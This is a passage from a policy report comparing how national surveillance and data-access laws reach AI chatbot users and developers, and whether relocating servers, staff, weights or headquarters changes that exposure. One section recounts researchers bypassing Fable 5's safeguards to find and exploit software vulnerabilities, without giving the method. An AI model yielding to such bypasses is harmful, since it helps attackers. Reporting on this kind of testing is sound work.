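A chatbot could also fall under a renewed Section 702 even if the Stored Communications Act didn't cover it. In 2024 Congress extended the law's duty to assist so that it covers many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. If a court decided that a free chatbot was neither a communication service nor a computing service, its users could lose the American ban on sending chats abroad and still be exposed to surveillance by American intelligence agencies.

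*National security letters* are demands that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations. Letters to communication providers cover basic records, such as a customer's name, address and length of service, but not chats. The FBI can usually forbid the company to tell the customer, though the company can ask a court to review the demand and the secrecy requirement. Anthropic reports these letters and intelligence orders together as a single broad range, so outsiders can't tell whether it has received any letters.

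### What Europeans can do about American surveillance

The EU's Court of Justice struck down data transfer deals with the United States in 2015 and 2020. As CSIS explains, the 2020 ruling meant that the United States had to limit its surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and give Europeans access to judicial redress. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that adopted those limits and created a Data Protection Review Court within the Justice Department.

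Only two people had taken complaints to that court by May 2026, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026). Most targets of surveillance never find out about it, so the low number doesn't show that surveillance is rare. Critics object that the president can remove the court's judges and could cancel the order that created it. Philippe Latombe, a French politician who challenged the current transfer deal and lost, has appealed to the Court of Justice.

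A Brazilian user has even less protection, because the review court hears complaints only from people in places the US government has designated, mostly European countries. American law therefore protects the suspect in Recife well from the Brazilian government but hardly at all from the US government.

### British surveillance

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act gives the intelligence agencies some of the broadest powers in any democracy. They can intercept one person's messages, hack devices and collect communications in bulk. A minister and, normally, a senior judge must approve an interception warrant. A separate tribunal hears complaints, and inspectors check how the agencies use their powers. These safeguards are substantial, but the government can also give a provider a secret notice requiring it to maintain surveillance capabilities, as it did with Apple.

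British law protects people in Britain from bulk interception more than it protects people abroad. The interception must aim mainly at communications of people outside the British Islands. Analysts generally need another warrant to select the messages of someone in Britain from that collection, but they don't need one for a chatbot user in Recife. People abroad can at least complain, since the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Britain's privacy obligations covered two people who lived in other countries.

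### Swiss rules and their proposed revision

Switzerland's intelligence service monitors cross-border communications, despite the country's reputation for privacy. It captures data from cables and radio signals and searches it for chosen terms. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) ruled that this system violated the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's press release, *Massenüberwachung der grenzüberschreitenden Kommunikation ist nicht grundrechtskonform* (2025), notes that an independent court already had to approve cable surveillance in advance. But the law did not protect journalists' sources or lawyer-client conversations, and it lacked effective supervision and an effective way for people to complain afterwards.

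The court gave lawmakers five years to fix the law and let the surveillance continue in the meantime, so users don't benefit immediately. The ruling is still good evidence that Swiss courts will check the state's powers. The government promised a bill for autumn 2026, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025).

A separate intelligence bill is already in parliament. The most intrusive measures need approval from the Federal Administrative Court and then the defence minister, according to news.save.ch's *Revision of the Intelligence Service Act*. The government dropped a plan to allow surveillance of lawyers and doctors as third parties. It also proposed to exempt everyone living in Switzerland from cable surveillance, which would leave a Swiss provider's foreign customers less protected than Swiss residents. The lower house backed the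 bill and added further powers, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will dem Nachrichtendienst KI-Profiling erlauben* (2022, since updated).

The dispute that matters most to technology companies is about police surveillance. In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed new duties for online communication services, with three levels of duties based on a service's revenue and number of users. Services with more than 5,000 users would have to identify their customers, according to heise online's *Surveillance*. Some larger ones would also have to retain data and answer certain police requests automatically. A Swiss official quoted in Le News' *Swiss digital surveillance plan heavily criticised* (2025) says that end-to-end encryption would be unaffected and that the duties of Threema, a Swiss messaging company, would not change substantially. Threema says it would have to give up its practice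 of collecting as little data as possible.

Threema's objection is serious because a rule can end anonymous accounts even if it does not affect encryption. This applies to chatbots too, since requiring a provider to check identity cards would give it information to hand over to a foreign prosecutor. A provider that never asked for users' names would have little to disclose.

More than 200 people and organizations commented on the proposal, most of them critically, and the government planned to hold a second consultation. *Regulierungsfolgenabschätzung* (Altorfer, Rutz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original plan would be much more intrusive than comparable rules in the EU and the United States, where governments have abandoned blanket data retention or never introduced it. FONGIT, a Geneva foundation that supports start-ups, paid for the study. It estimates the economic loss by 2035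 at between CHF 3 billion and CHF 36 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. The legal comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

### Ireland, Germany and the wider EU

Surveillance law varies across the EU because member states keep most responsibility for national security, though EU courts can review some of what they require from providers. Irish law has long let the justice minister authorize interception without a judge's prior approval, which is a weaker legal safeguard than the British system provides. But Ireland has no large signals intelligence agency, so the Irish state probably poses less practical danger to foreign users.

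Germany has stronger courts in this area and a more active intelligence service. Its constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by Germany's foreign intelligence agency. The US Supreme Court has never recognized a comparable protection. In October 2024 the German court found parts of another surveillance law unconstitutional and gave lawmakers until the end of 2026 to fix them.

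The correction may leave users with less protection in other ways. In July 2026 the interior ministry gave outside groups ten days to comment on a 707-page draft. Writing for Reporters Without Borders, Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) accept in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* that Germany needs a reform, but argue that broad exceptions would leave journalists' sources with little real protection. Leisegang (2026) reports in *Ein erheblicher Überwachungsdruck für die Gesellschaft* that Germany's data protection commissioner also considers the plan disproportionate.

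### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Intelligence agencies may ask companies for any help the agencies need. The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and act lawfully, and Chinese officials have argued that foreign critics exaggerate its reach. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

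China is the clearest case of a country that protects data well from foreign governments but badly from its own. It has no independent institution that could enforce a limit on government demands, and this matters more than the wording of its laws. A company cannot realistically fight a demand from the security services in a public court, and a user would probably never hear of it.

### Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

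Canadian courts protect residents' data unusually well. In *Spencer* (2014) and *Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in subscriber details and IP addresses, which American investigators can often get with a subpoena. The Balsillie Papers report calls the two countries' constitutional standards "fundamentally incompatible". That was fair in March 2026, but the US Supreme Court narrowed the gap between them in June with *Chatrie*. Canada's Bill C-22 could narrow it further by giving the Canadian government new power over how providers build their systems.

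Canada's foreign intelligence agency is not allowed to target Canadians or anyone in Canada, but that rule doesn't protect a Brazilian who uses a Canadian chatbot from Brazil.

Japan has comparatively limited interception powers. Its wiretapping law requires a judge's warrant and covers only certain serious crimes. In 2025 parliament passed a cyber defence law that will let the government analyse technical data from cross-border traffic, such as IP addresses. An independent commission will supervise this analysis, and the law isn't meant to let officials read the content of messages.

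A foreign government asking Singapore for chats faces more formal review than the Singapore police do. The foreign request must go through the Attorney-General and a court, but local police can order a company to produce stored data without going to a judge first. Singapore's data protection law does not bind public agencies, and its constitution contains no express right to privacy.

The United Arab Emirates' federal data protection law similarly exempts government data and the security agencies. Dubai's international financial centre has its own privacy law, under which a company should check that an official request is valid and proportionate. But federal criminal law still applies there. A developer may also find it hard to resist a government that is its investor, its largest customer and its regulator.

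### Residents, foreign users and developers

American law gives different protections to a user in the United States, a user abroad and the provider. The Fourth Amendment protects a resident of Ohio, and the government may not target her under Section 702. The suspect in Recife may have neither protection, although the ban on sending chats abroad covers them both equally. OpenAI can challenge an intelligence directive in court and can invoke the First Amendment if the government tries to dictate what its model says.

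The American ban protects customers' communications but not the developer's own documents, such as safety test results or model weights. If a Brazilian prosecutor wanted OpenAI's internal emails about a dangerous feature, the ban would not stop the company from sending them. OpenAI could refuse because Brazil has no power over it in California, at least if Brazil couldn't put pressure on its business in Brazil. French and Chinese blocking laws cover commercial or technical information more directly.

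European law also protects foreign users. The GDPR applies to a company established in the EU wherever its customers live, so a Brazilian who used Mistral's chatbot would have rights under it. A developer in the EU can go to EU courts, but the Commission can restrict or recall its model. A British developer may have to comply with a secret notice, and a Chinese developer may have to undergo a security assessment.

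### The case for the United States as the strongest shield

The best argument for the United States is that it bars providers from sending chats to most foreign governments and requires a judge to review treaty requests. The conduct must also be a serious crime in the United States, so a government that prosecutes someone for criticizing a ruler or insulting a religion will almost never get the chats. The Apple dispute also showed that the US government will pressure even a close ally.

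No other democracy in the table offers this exact combination. An American provider is probably the safest choice for someone accused of a speech offence by a government without a CLOUD Act agreement, if the Stored Communications Act covers the service.

That condition matters a lot for free chatbots. The ban also doesn't cover account details, and a name and IP address may be all an authoritarian government needs to make an arrest. None of these protections helps a user who fears the US government.

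### The case for the European Union as the strongest shield

European data protection law covers account details as well as chats. It applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a communication service, and training on users' conversations doesn't exempt a company. If the Recife suspect used Mistral, the company would need a lawful ground even to tell Brazilian police his name. Users can complain to a regulator that can impose large fines, and the Court of Justice has twice issued rulings that disrupted transatlantic business because of concerns about foreign surveillance.

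Supporters can also argue that European courts protect people against their home states better than American courts do, because they don't limit privacy rights to citizens and residents. The German ruling on foreigners abroad is the best example.

The EU is a weaker barrier to criminal investigators because Article 48 has exceptions and no clear record of enforcement. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French government data would never reach US authorities without French permission. The Balsillie Papers report cites this as proof that corporate promises can't override American law. A European address protects a user's data from US authorities only if no American company controls that data.

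The EU's e-evidence rules deliberately make it easy for a judge in one member state to obtain chats from another within days. The United States therefore has the stronger claim to protecting the content of chats, particularly in speech cases. When an order comes from outside the EU, the EU has the stronger claim to protecting account details and a user's right to complain.

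## Would locating elsewhere reduce a developer's exposure?

A server in Frankfurt does little to protect users from US government orders if an American company can still open their chats. A developer that wants less exposure to government orders therefore has to decide what to move: its servers, the subsidiary that contracts with users, the staff who can open the data, the model's weights or the parent company. Most of these moves give a new government some power over the company and reduce the old government's power less than people tend to expect.

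### Moving the servers

If an American developer moves its European users' chats from Virginia to Frankfurt, German police can search the data centre and seize the machines. American police lose very little access, because an engineer in San Francisco can still run the search their warrant requires. The move also doesn't change a French judge's power to order the developer to hand over the chats.

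Server location matters more in a country where the company has no other assets. If a developer's only assets in Brazil are servers in São Paulo, removing them leaves the Brazilian police with nothing to seize, though the government could still block the service.

Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate on 10 June 2025 shows the limits of local storage. Pierre Lagarde, a technical director, said that since January Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data would stay in the EU, even during processing. Senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French authorization. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he replied, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned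 data from schools, town halls and other public bodies that buy through a central purchasing agency. Carniaux added that Microsoft resisted unfounded requests and that none had affected a European company in recent years.

A National Assembly inquiry returned to the subject in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, knew of one case in three years involving a private company and none involving public administrations. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would be legally required to hand over data once it had lost every appeal. De Bilbao did not answer yes or no, but offered to respond in writing. Google's representative said his company complied when a judge ordered it to cooperate. These disclosures seem to be rare, but the committee's chair doubted that companies could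 give exact totals when some American demands are secret.

### Separate ownership and separate keys

Defenders of "sovereign" cloud services reply that an American order achieves nothing if the American company can't read the data, for example because the customer holds the encryption keys. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told the inquiry that a company has to provide only data it can technically access, and that its servers block access by its own staff. Customer-held keys can protect a chatbot's saved conversations, but the model still has to process each prompt in readable form, so the design must also protect the machine that runs the model.

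France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does not think encryption is enough, partly because the keys are usually in the cloud too. In a report to the French Senate, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, Richard (2025) gives this as a reason to choose a provider that foreign law does not reach.

A stronger design also separates ownership. Orange and Capgemini, two French companies, created Bleu, a cloud service that uses Microsoft's technology. Microsoft says it has no shares in Bleu or operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. The defence company Thales controls a similar service, S3NS, in which Google has an observer's seat without a vote or veto. An American court could order Microsoft or Google to produce only data they control, so a warrant served on either company for these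 customers' data should fail.

ANSSI certifies such services under a scheme called SecNumCloud. The provider must have its head office in the EU. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of it, and non-European shareholders together may not own more than 39%. The certified version of a service costs about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary one.

Separate ownership protects well against an order for data, but less well if the American supplier has to stop supplying. Microsoft's witnesses acknowledged that losing its American technology links would affect Bleu. Bleu could presumably keep running the software it has, but it would eventually need security updates. AWS says its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with European staff, could keep running even if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But Amazon owns it, so an American judge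 could still ask whether Amazon can make its subsidiary produce the data.

### Moving the subsidiary or the staff

In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The change affected OpenAI's dealings with regulators more than its exposure to police. Ireland's data protection authority now normally leads cases against the company. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* says many people consider the Irish authority slow and lenient.

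The American government kept its power over OpenAI's parent company after OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, told ITPro that the American headquarters still made the important design decisions, so some European regulators might not accept that the Irish company was really in charge. The subsidiary also gives European judges a company to send orders to and fine. But OpenAI could not have avoided this by staying out of Ireland, because a provider that offers a covered service in the EU without an office there must still name a legal representative.

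Moving staff out of a country can reduce cruder kinds of pressure, such as the arrest of a local manager, which is partly why X closed its Brazilian office in 2024. If the engineers who can open European chats worked in Dublin, the American parent could also more easily argue that it doesn't control those chats. That argument wouldn't be conclusive, because a parent can usually give its subsidiary instructions. An American court can also subpoena a US citizen who lives in Dublin.

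### Moving the weights

Copying a model's weights to Frankfurt gives the German authorities a copy they could seize, but it doesn't free the developer from American law or change its duties under the EU AI Act, which apply to any model on the EU market. The transfer may also need an American export licence. A rule from January 2025 would have required one for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but a year later it used export controls to stop foreigners from using a model.

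### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a few cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

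A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company complied but argued that the government should block a model only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

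The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the order was probably based on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

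Anthropic's customers lost access to its models even when the models ran on foreign servers. LBC reported that AWS, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A French company using Fable 5 from a data centre in Paris lost access at the same time as everyone else.

On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had worked with the government on a new classifier, a separate AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, quick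 warnings about serious ways around their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments.

In less than three weeks, the US government cut off foreign users and obtained a worldwide change in how a model responds. The Commerce Department had direct power over Anthropic, whereas a foreign regulator would have needed some leverage over the company's business to do the same.

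Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access. The episode may also have created more data for governments to request. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this information, foreign police could ask for it along with other account details.

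### Moving the parent company

Moving the parent company would reduce American power over the developer much more than any of the other moves, if control of the data and the weights moved too. A registered office in Paris would change little if the executives and engineers stayed in San Francisco. The United States would also keep its power over any American subsidiary, and perhaps over the French parent if it had enough American customers. Canada's case against OVHcloud shows that foreign courts can still claim power over a company that does business in their country, even if its head office and servers are in France.

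American intelligence agencies would lose much of their power to compel the company's help, but they might not need that help. Richard points out that Executive Order 12333 allows them to collect data abroad, including in bulk. They have to do this without the company's cooperation, which is harder, but no court needs to review the rules for choosing targets. A user in Recife could therefore end up with less protection from American surveillance.

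The developer would also lose some useful protection by moving. If it were no longer American, it would find it harder to argue that US law forbids it to send a user's chats to a foreign government. It would have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection if a European regulator wanted the model to answer differently, and French police could order it to produce data without a cross-border procedure.

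France may want more control over its AI companies too. Cyrielle Chatelain has published a summary proposing that the state hold "golden shares" in Mistral. Such shares carry special rights, often including a veto over a sale. They wouldn't necessarily let the government switch off a model, but a developer that left the United States to avoid political control might not welcome them.

### Three companies compared

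Suppose three companies offer similar chatbots that save users' conversations. The first is American and has an Irish subsidiary, the second is French and has customers in the United States, and the third is Swiss and has no foreign offices. The table assumes that the American and European laws on user data cover all three.

| Demand | American developer, Irish subsidiary | French developer, American customers | Swiss provider, no foreign offices |
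|---|---|---|---|
| Recife prosecutor wants a Brazilian user's chats | Treaty request to the US, which fails if the conduct is legal there | Treaty request to France | Treaty request to Switzerland, usually with a right to appeal |
| Lyon judge wants a German user's chats | European Production Order to the Irish company | Ordinary French order | European Production Order to its EU representative, and a Swiss permit |
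| FBI wants the same chats | Warrant to the parent | Treaty request, or a warrant if a US court finds jurisdiction and control | Usually a treaty request |
| European Commission wants the model changed | Order backed by fines it can collect in Europe | Order backed by fines it can collect in Europe | Order if the model is on the EU market, but fines are harder to collect |
| Home state wants to cut off foreign users | The US did this with Fable 5 | No known case | No known case |

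The Swiss provider seems the least exposed, but mostly because it has so little abroad. If it opened a sales office in New York, an American court could give orders to the staff there and seize money, although it would still have to decide who controlled the chats. Even without that office, the provider can't serve EU users without falling under the e-evidence rules.

The American developer is most exposed to its own government, but is also best able to refuse the Brazilian request in the speech case. The French developer lacks that advantage and is easier for French police to reach. Its main gain is less exposure to American investigators, particularly if no one in its American sales office can open the chats.

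### The EU's proposed assurance levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Fable 5 directive, the European Commission proposed a law that would sort cloud services by how far foreign governments can interfere with them. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives two main reasons, that foreign laws can require companies to hand over data and that a decision abroad could interrupt a service. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree before the proposal becomes law.

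The proposal has four levels, which Inside Global Tech (2026) describes in detail.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must have no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government. |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU and a cybersecurity certificate. A foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. |
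| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, or in a country the Commission has approved. |
| 4 | No foreign control, without exceptions, and effective control over all the software. |

Moving servers to Europe would therefore satisfy part of level 1, moving staff would help with level 2, and level 3 would normally require a European parent company. Nearly every cloud provider that sells to the public sector would need level 1. Member states and EU bodies would assess the risks and decide which services in fields such as health care, energy and policing need a higher level. A hospital that used an AI model through a cloud service would presumably have to check that service's level.

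The Fable 5 directive makes the higher levels harder for American companies to reach. To approve a country for level 3, the Commission would have to find that that country's government cannot compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The United States would struggle to meet that condition now. At level 2, an American AI developer would also find it hard to promise that it had no exposure to American trade controls. Bleu and S3NS might qualify for level 3, but level 4 would be difficult because much of their software comes from Microsoft and Google.

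At DFRLab's June workshop on digital sovereignty, some participants argued that contracts and technical standards can't remove a company's duty to obey its home state, so European ownership is necessary. Others replied that requiring it for ordinary cloud use would raise costs and reduce capacity, because European alternatives do not yet exist on the same scale. The case for European ownership seems strong for police files and hospital systems, where a sudden loss of service could be dangerous, but much weaker for a town's leisure bookings.

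Participants also disagreed about the risk of an American "kill switch". Some noted that individual countries had lost access to SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages, without the whole system collapsing. But the system's survival would be little help to a country that was cut off.

### What developers have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added an Irish company that contracts with European customers, without moving their headquarters. These arrangements make sense for companies that want one main data protection regulator in the EU, and neither company seems to have presented them as a way to escape American warrants.

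Mistral, a French developer, has made its location part of its sales pitch. When it announced its own computing service in June 2025, it presented the service as an alternative to American and Chinese cloud providers. But Microsoft and AWS also offer Mistral's models, as both companies told the National Assembly. A Lyon law firm that uses a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud may therefore leave its chats with an American company.

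Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted email, has moved infrastructure out of Switzerland because of proposed Swiss surveillance rules. When it launched its chatbot, Lumo, in July 2025, it said it was moving most of its physical infrastructure, starting with Lumo. It named Germany and Norway as destinations but kept its headquarters in Geneva. The Swiss government therefore still has power over the company, although the move would make it easier for Proton to leave altogether if the rules passed.

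No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters to avoid orders to hand over data or change its models. The nearest example is Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent and moved from China to Singapore in 2025. It doesn't train frontier models, and it seems to have moved mainly for access to American investment and technology. Despite the move, after Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

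### What a move would cost

A developer that moved from California to France would first need somewhere to train and run its models. The Commission admits that a shortage of data centres makes Europe less attractive to technology investors than places where computing power is cheaper and more plentiful. It wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Until then, the developer might have to rent machines from an American cloud company, which would restore some of the exposure it had moved to avoid. Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

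Electricity is another constraint. According to Chatelain's summary, only 9% of energy capacity goes to European companies, apparently referring to power for data centres in France. To address the shortage, the Cloud and AI Development Act would create special zones where data centre projects could get permits within 12 months.

The United States also leads in private investment in AI, and participants in DFRLab's workshop thought European public funds were far too small to close the gap. A developer in Paris can take American money, but it could lose access to the public contracts that made Paris attractive if American investors gained control of the company. SecNumCloud's limits on foreign ownership would create a similar problem for a developer that ran its own cloud.

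Export controls affect developers on both sides of the Atlantic. An American company can lose its foreign customers within hours, as Anthropic did. A French company is safer from that kind of order, but it probably trains its models on American-designed chips, whose sale the US government can restrict. The Fable 5 directive also gave companies a reason to employ some researchers outside the United States, since many of the people who build American models are foreign nationals. But moving them to London or Paris would not have helped alone, because they would still have needed access to models that American law didn't control.

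Selling to Europe's public sector is the best commercial reason to have a European parent company. Richard reports that 70% of the French state's new cloud contracts already go to sovereign services. A smaller provider that runs open-weight models for hospitals and ministries could earn enough from such customers to justify the higher costs. A frontier developer with American investors, data centres and researchers would have to give up much more, and it would still face orders in every large market where it wanted to sell.
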